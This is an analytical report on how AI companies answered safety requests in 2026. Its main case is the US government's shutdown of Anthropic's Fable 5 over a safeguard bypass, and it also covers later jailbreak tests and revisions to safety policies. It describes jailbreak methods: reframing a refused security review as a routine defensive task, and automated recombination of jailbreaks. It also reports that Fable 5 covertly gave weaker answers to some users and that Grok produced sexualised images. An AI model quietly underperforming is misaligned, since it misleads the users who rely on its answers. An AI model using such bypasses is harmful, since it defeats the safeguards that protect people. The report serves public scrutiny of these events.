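Sacks wrote that Anthropic had always said safety must come first, but in this case had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call minor. White House officials told Politico that they had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he would not take the system down over a known vulnerability.

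The accusation has a good argument behind it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards separated a public product from one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell freely. A reported flaw in those safeguards cast doubt on the reason for considering the release acceptable. On Friday afternoon the two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and a short pause would have let them find out. Anthropic could have lifted the pause within days, but the harm from a successful attack on a bank or hospital would have been irreversible.

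Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-day pause would have cost Anthropic and its customers $100 million, and that a serious breach would have done $10 billion of damage. The pause would have been worth it if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing the breach. A company that had spent months describing this kind of attack would need strong evidence to put the chance below 1%.

The weak point in the argument is the inference that a bypass must be dangerous because the model is. A company that calls its model dangerous need not call every bypass serious, because a bypass may unlock only a small and harmless part of what the model can do. Anthropic had also predicted in its launch post that some jailbreaks would succeed, and had distinguished universal ones from the rest, so it did not invent the distinction to escape the government's demand.

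Sacks has been inconsistent too. Herrera and Nolan recall that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Axios credits him with keeping the June executive order voluntary. Yet eight months after that accusation, he was using Anthropic's warnings as proof that the danger was real. His argument may still be right, but his inconsistency is a reason to give more weight to the technical evidence than to his surprise at Anthropic's conduct.

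The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that some observers blamed Anthropic's marketing, since a company that keeps calling its technology dangerous should expect a government to believe it. The article adds that Anthropic publicly welcomed the executive order but released Fable 5 before the review process existed. If Anthropic had explicit approval, as it says, this criticism is much weaker.

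### The argument against a recall

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested this claim in the two weeks after the shutdown and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

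Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned the discovery of vulnerabilities but not the demonstration code. This made the finding look a little milder than it was, but the later tests suggest that the omission made no practical difference.

If those tests are right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop this particular use, because anyone who wanted the same help could get it from another model, including Opus 4.8, to which Fable 5 passes the requests it blocks. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported that Amazon had found the same behaviours in every leading model it tested, including one of its own. If this bypass was reason enough to withdraw Fable 5, it was also reason enough to withdraw the others, which is what Anthropic meant when it said that the standard would halt all new releases.

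An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. That position is coherent if the bypass gave users abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Fox Business reported that the bypass opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, while Anthropic says it exposed none of them. Much of the dispute depends on which account is correct, and the government has published no test that answers this question.

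Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has designed vulnerability programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon, knew more about Amazon's report than any other outsider. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when they presented the work as an ordinary defensive task. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

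Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help to find, repair and test flaws. She thought that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence. Her conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because Fable 5 had refused the direct request, so the researchers did obtain something that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic also calls the technique a bypass. It says that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within that margin.

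There is some reason to question her independence, because Anthropic chose her and decided what to show her. But Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic report in which she says Anthropic is not paying her, and she sits on one of the Commerce Department's own technical advisory committees. A group of security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. By her account, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their support shows how much they valued the model for defence but provides little evidence about the bypass.

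Amazon's position is less clear. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips, and it stood to lose from a shutdown. A warning is usually more believable when it hurts whoever gives it. But Amazon also sells cloud services to the government and makes competing models, and it may simply have been answering officials' questions. Jassy's remark about all developers' models suggests he may not have been asking for Fable 5 in particular to be withdrawn. Amazon has declined to discuss the conversations.

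### Doubts about the legal basis

Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department instead used a letter under the export rules, which let the department tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export rules support the order. One provision Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals in general. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but Fable 5 users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce had also previously classified cloud computing as a service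 outside the rules.

Commerce could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by collecting large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has often warned of this, so another of its warnings could have helped the government's case. But Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

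Doubts about the demand's legal basis don't settle whether the model was dangerous. They matter more for what other developers will learn from the episode. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warns that the episode could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models (Nolan, 2026). If disclosure can lead to a shutdown within a day, a company has more to lose by admitting a flaw.

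### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, but on Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after almost 19 days offline.

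Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the rest yield too little detail to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic itself claims only that it is over 99%. According to Anthropic's summary, rather than a report by CAISI, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the government forced the model offline.

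The repair makes Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic has not said how many more. Moussouris had said that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without harming defence, and she was partly right. Anthropic could block the technique, but only by also turning away more legitimate work. After the model's return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way while attackers carry on.

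Anthropic also proposed a common set of four criteria for judging how severe a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic has not published scores for Amazon's technique, so the last column below is an estimate based on the public descriptions.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes users well beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts | Low, if weaker models can do the same |
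| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low on Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and takes little skill | Low to medium, because it needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Low at first, then high once the press had described it |

Anthropic's four criteria favour its side of the June dispute, since the first is whether other tools can already do the same thing. That criterion is still sensible, and a similar scale that CNAS had proposed four days earlier also includes it. The CNAS scale adds whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also when the model acts as an agent over a long task. Anthropic's criteria do not cover this separately, although UK AISI's pre-launch results suggest that it matters.

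The proposal does not give a severity score at which Anthropic would take a model offline, which is the decision that caused the conflict. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already in use to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

The company also made four commitments to the US government:

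- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with the testing.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards so that the government can test them independently.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide what it calls a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
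- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so some of these commitments continue existing practice. Early access to safeguards is perhaps the most useful, because a dispute like the one in June is easier to settle before a launch than after. But the commitments have no dates or minimum amounts, and Anthropic decides which models materially advance the relevant abilities and which jailbreaks are significant.

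### What later tests found

Later evidence supports both the government's claim that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic's claim that they were much stronger than those on its earlier models. The security firm 0DIN had tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on the model before the shutdown. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on the older Opus 4.7. The shutdown cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN also sells a scanning tool, so it has an interest in showing that such testing is necessary.

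FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a broader comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), on 29 July. It broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one.

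FAR.AI's automated tool found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The tool broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each, and Grok 4.5's safeguards against cyberattacks alone for $24. These figures make it harder to justify singling out Fable 5 for weak safeguards, though a weaker safeguard on a less capable model may be less dangerous. FAR.AI also probably tested the strengthened version of Fable 5, since it published four weeks after the model returned. It held back some attacks and warns that a skilled attacker would do better than its tool.

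Neither test establishes what the NSA found. On the public evidence, the government was right that the safeguards had a weakness, but it has not shown that the weakness was dangerous enough to justify a worldwide shutdown.

### What the episode says about Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's clearest choice on 12 June was to keep Fable 5 running while it argued. It trusted its own assessment over the officials', and it had large commercial reasons to do so. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, it had filed to sell shares to the public, and the model was its newest product. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have made the same choice, but so might a careful company that had read Amazon's report and knew that weaker models could do the same things.

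Under the invented percentages used earlier for refusals, someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that the demand was well founded should lower their estimate of the chance that Anthropic is committed to safety from 50% to about 42%. Someone who trusts the NSA's unpublished analysis and thinks there is a 75% chance that the demand was well founded should lower that estimate to about 29%. The government could narrow this gap by publishing even a redacted version of what the NSA found.

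Anthropic's later cooperation, like its compliance with the directive, is weak evidence. It agreed to block a behaviour it regarded as harmless, despite some drawbacks for its users, but its most valuable models were offline until the government was satisfied.

Anthropic's conduct before the launch is more informative because it was voluntary. In the final month, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and it accepted that customers would complain about blocked requests. It also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks, which it says has carried real costs. However, it gave UK AISI only a brief period for testing and launched the model after UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's launch post described the aim as releasing the model "both safely and quickly",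 and the company was evidently willing to accept some risk for speed.

A jailbreak that gave the public abilities no weaker model has would be a harder test. No one has publicly demonstrated such a jailbreak for Fable 5, so the events of June do not show whether Anthropic would withdraw a flagship model in response to one without an order.

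## Other requests: what companies accepted, refused or could not satisfy

Few requests are as burdensome for a company as withdrawing its newest model. In the weeks around the June dispute, Anthropic agreed to two much less burdensome requests, one from the government and one from researchers.

### Two requests that Anthropic accepted quickly

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to which it wanted to give access to Mythos. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecom company, of ties to China. The government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecom company, and a source close to Anthropic says it did so quickly. Other press accounts identified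 the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

The grounds for the suspicion are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the request was well founded. By agreeing, Anthropic lost one customer out of well over a hundred. If officials were wrong, most of the harm fell on the telecom company, which lost a tool for finding flaws in its own network.

Researchers made the other request within hours of Fable 5's launch on 9 June. In one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would not be notified when this happened, although they did see a notice when Fable 5 blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that it avoided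 helping the people most willing to break its terms.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections to the limits. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for this kind of research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that justifies monopolistic behaviour. By the early afternoon of 10 June, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible.

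Anthropic kept the limits on Fable 5, but users would now learn when they applied. The company warned that the change might also cause more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. This was still a real and quick concession, but the researchers had an easier case to make than the officials who telephoned two days later. Anthropic had described the practice in its system card, so nobody needed to establish the facts, and it could fix the problem without taking the model off sale.

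### The limited release of OpenAI's Sol

About two weeks after Fable 5 went offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, the generation that includes Sol. (GPT-6 Sol, launched in September, is a later model.) Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, wanted only a small set of government-approved partners to have the model at first. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

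A source told Axios that the officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate. As far as is known, they had no particular jailbreak in mind, so their reason was less specific than Amazon's report on Fable 5. But a limit before launch is easier to accept than a withdrawal, because nobody depends on the product yet.

According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, OpenAI agreed to the request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later. The expected cost was therefore a few weeks of sales. The security researchers at FAR.AI published their tests of Sol on 29 July, which suggests that the tightest limits had ended by then.

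OpenAI and Anthropic faced different choices, so their responses are a poor basis for calling one cooperative and the other stubborn. The government had just shut down a rival's best models, and OpenAI could expect similar treatment if it refused. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence of its priorities, as is Anthropic's compliance with the June directive. The source also told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the Fable 5 shutdown. That would be stronger evidence, because the threat was less obvious then, but the claim comes only from that one anonymous source.

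The request was also hard to reconcile with the administration's own rules. Under the June executive order, voluntary review 30 days before a wider release was not to become a licensing regime. OpenAI executives said in a briefing on 26 June that the review process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. No criteria for lifting the restriction had been published when OpenAI agreed to it.

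The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report that by August Anthropic and OpenAI had come to need government approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable models early. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

### When two governments want different things

UK AISI had examined Anthropic's earlier models before their release, but on 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, although it had let similar American organisations test it (cited in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

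Anthropic gave no direct reason. Its launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. The British government's public reply was mild, saying that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the industry, including Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes more worry in private, including fears in Britain that Washington alone would review the most advanced models.

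Anthropic released the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5.1, with stronger safeguards, so UK AISI could presumably attack those safeguards after the launch like any other customer. But it could not test them before the launch, when Anthropic could still have fixed a flaw before anyone exploited it, and it could not easily measure what the model does with the safeguards relaxed. Anthropic did commission tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards from two outside organisations, and automated tests from the security firm Gray Swan, and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. However, UK AISI had been unusually good at this work, as its brief test of Fable 5 showed.

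Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model", and added that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

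That second reason is partly convincing. A model that finds flaws in software can find them in government software, and a government will want to fix its own first. But this doesn't explain why British testers couldn't work at the same time as American ones, unless the White House feared that the British would leak or exploit what they found, which the official didn't say.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far, citing Mythos 5.1. Whether the White House asked before that launch or Anthropic held the model back on its own initiative is unclear. After the shutdown in June, Anthropic had good reason to be cautious about giving a new model to foreign officials, even without being asked. OpenAI's position is less clear. According to Jones, UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the week of its release at the start of September, so OpenAI was still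 cooperating with the British when Anthropic was not. Neither company would comment on the White House request.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported three days later that UK AISI would not get access to them. The companies could not satisfy both governments on that timetable. But the White House had asked to be the first tester, not the only one, so either company could in principle have waited for the American review to finish and then given UK AISI a few weeks before launching. This would have delayed its launch while competitors kept releasing models, and there is no public sign that either company offered to accept that delay.

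The White House backed down within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British government confirmed the next day that testing would continue. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) quotes him sounding cautious about how long it would last: "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed". If Anthropic or OpenAI also argued for the British testers, they did so privately.

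### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

The best-known refusal of 2026 ran in the opposite direction. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out what followed, from a later court opinion:

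- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new wording.
- Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never before applied that label to an American company. The label also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the administration told every other federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. By refusing, Anthropic therefore lost much more than one contract. The government's behaviour soon cast some doubt on how dangerous it thought Claude was. By early May, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and adopt Anthropic's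 newer models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Anthropic went to court and has so far won one ruling and lost one. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had retaliated unlawfully. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she also found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that the Pentagon could not use a contract dispute to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated business.

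A month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, instead upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, which rests on a 2018 procurement law. The judges held, two to one, that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude's continued use. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argues that the decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

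In February Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing the Pentagon's terms in order to keep two limits on its product, and this generally strengthened its safety image. In June it refused a request for more caution and kept Fable 5 on sale, which critics said contradicted that image. A company that cared only about money would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept Fable 5 on sale, so only the February decision is evidence of a commitment to safety.

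Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon in February is also imperfect evidence. Anthropic may have expected the refusal to win it customers and recruits, and it probably did not foresee the full penalty. The refusal also did little to stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier. And it does not show how Anthropic responds when outsiders want it to be more careful than it had planned, because here Anthropic was the one asking for caution.

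A less flattering reading is that Anthropic trusted its own judgement of the risks over the government's in both decisions. People who think elected governments should have the last word on military technology could object to both refusals. Those who mainly want a company to keep to its published limits will approve of the first, and their view of the second will depend on whether they believe the bypass was serious.

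### Requests to xAI, Google and the chatbot makers

Companies that talk less about catastrophe also get safety requests. In late December 2025, users of X, xAI's social network, began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

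Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and demanded an explanation by 9 January. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but subscribers still could. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, while Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 14 January X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to put real people into revealing clothing. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

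The evidence was very strong because the images were public. X still took nine days from Ofcom's first contact to announce a general restriction, and it acted in steps as the threats grew. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in the weeks after the restriction, it still sexualised photographs in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, under the label "experimental", and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to say which outside bodies had tested each model and when.

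Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. This did not address the letter's main complaint, which was about timing, because a test done after release cannot inform the decision to release. The letter was right about the delay, as anyone could confirm by comparing the two publication dates. It is less clear that the delay broke a promise, because the Seoul text set no deadline for reports. Agreeing would have cost Google little money, but outsiders could then have held it to a fixed date at every launch.

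State attorneys general asked for much more. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. In December, 42 wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions, citing deaths and other serious harm. The recipients included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, a group with both careful and careless reputations. The attorneys general asked for independent audits. They also asked companies to let outside researchers evaluate models before release and publish without company approval, and to notify users who had been exposed to harmful answers.

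The attorneys general asked companies to send commitments to their offices by 16 January 2026, so a company could agree, refuse or ignore the request without the public finding out. Later changes are also hard to credit to the letter. Character.AI, a companion chatbot maker that received it, had already announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, and bereaved families were suing the company by then.

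### What the answers have in common

The table lists these requests alongside the June one. Its last column gives the main thing the company would lose, or did lose, by agreeing.

| Request | Who asked | Answer | Speed | Main cost of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a telecom company from Mythos | US government | Anthropic agreed | Quick, by its side's account | One customer |
| Allow any lawful use of Claude | Pentagon | Anthropic refused | Two days | Its two remaining limits |
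| End Fable 5's hidden limits | Researchers | Anthropic made them visible but kept them | About a day | Possibly more false alarms |
| Withdraw Fable 5 | US government | Anthropic declined until ordered | Same day | Sales of its newest model |
| Limit the release of GPT-5.6 | White House | OpenAI agreed, with reservations | Before launch | A few weeks of sales |
| Keep new models from UK AISI | White House | Anthropic apparently agreed; OpenAI unclear | Unclear | An outside test before launch |
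| Stop Grok sexualising photographs | Several regulators | X agreed in stages | Four to nine days | A popular feature |
| Report Gemini tests on a timetable | 60 British parliamentarians | Google denied any breach | Prompt | Freedom over timing |
| Accept audits and outside testing of chatbots | 42 attorneys general | Unclear | Deadline of about five weeks | Control over scrutiny |

The cost to the company and the power of the requester seem to explain these answers better than the quality of the evidence does. Anthropic cut off the telecom company, and OpenAI held back Sol, without any public proof of a specific danger. Anthropic resisted withdrawing Fable 5, even though that request came with a documented bypass. The parliamentarians had their facts right but could not enforce anything, and Google responded with a denial. The Pentagon case is the exception, because Anthropic refused a powerful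 customer at great expense.

Requests for lasting obligations were the least successful. Companies changed a setting, dropped a customer or postponed a launch, but none publicly accepted a fixed reporting timetable or regular independent audits. Anthropic came closest with its June commitments to the US government, which it made while its best models were offline.

Companies' responses did not closely match their reputations for safety. Anthropic responded faster than X, but it also faced easier requests. Nine cases are far too few to separate the effect of a company's character from the effect of how hard the requests were to meet.

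The cases are also a skewed sample, because requests that companies quietly accept rarely make the news. If a company accepts 90 of 100 requests, and journalists hear about one in ten of the acceptances and nine in ten of the refusals, they will report nine of each, and the company will look as if it agrees half the time. In the telecom case, the public knows that Anthropic acted quickly only because someone close to the company told reporters after a much more publicized dispute. Companies could correct this bias by publishing how many safety requests they receive and how they answer them, as many technology firms already do for government demands for user data.

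## Written commitments compared with later rules and product launches

A company's refusal of an outside safety request is hard to interpret because the request may have been a poor one. Safety frameworks avoid this problem because the company wrote the rules itself and presumably thought them reasonable. An outsider can compare a dated commitment with a later version of the framework or with a product launch, and ask whether the company followed the rule, reinterpreted it, ignored it or rewrote it.

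Companies do follow some of their rules. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below that threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026).

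However, the rule had just become slightly easier to follow. Earlier that month, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons threshold was mainly about large numbers of people misusing a model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

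Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy page to several small breaches during the policy's first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That reason is plausible, but a company that found the rule inconvenient would also give it.

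### The end of Anthropic's duty to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of the policy kept this duty and detailed the steps. Anthropic could first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it had to replace a released model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It expected this to be rarely necessary.

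Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
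|---|---|---|
| Security is not ready for a more capable model in training | Pause training until it is | No general duty to pause |
| Safeguards on a released model fall short | Use equivalent temporary measures or withdraw the model | Report the gap and explain whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold | Act as though it has | Publish the evidence and a judgement |
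| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | May lower its own, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Carry out its own plans, without a promise to meet the industry recommendations |
| Outside review | Roughly yearly check on procedures | The same check, plus expert review of some risk reports |

The new version is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, though it calls the goals "not hard commitments". It also promises to keep or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

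Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Version 3.0 defined such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. But Anthropic has no duty to delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and a dangerous one.

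Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could pause in other circumstances too. By version 3.4, Anthropic had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. A company can pause with or without such a statement, so outsiders can learn something about Anthropic's intentions from this wording but can't enforce it. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

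### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the highest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the highest levels loosely enough to comply with them, but this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

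In explaining the change, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, because finding those abilities could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

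Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, warning that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate rules that cut into returns, so even a company that started with safety in mind would face pressure to maximise profit. Gallagher's article comes from The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks when companies change or violate their safety policies. The group has more reason to publicise broken promises than kept ones, but many of its claims rest on published scores and dates that others can check.

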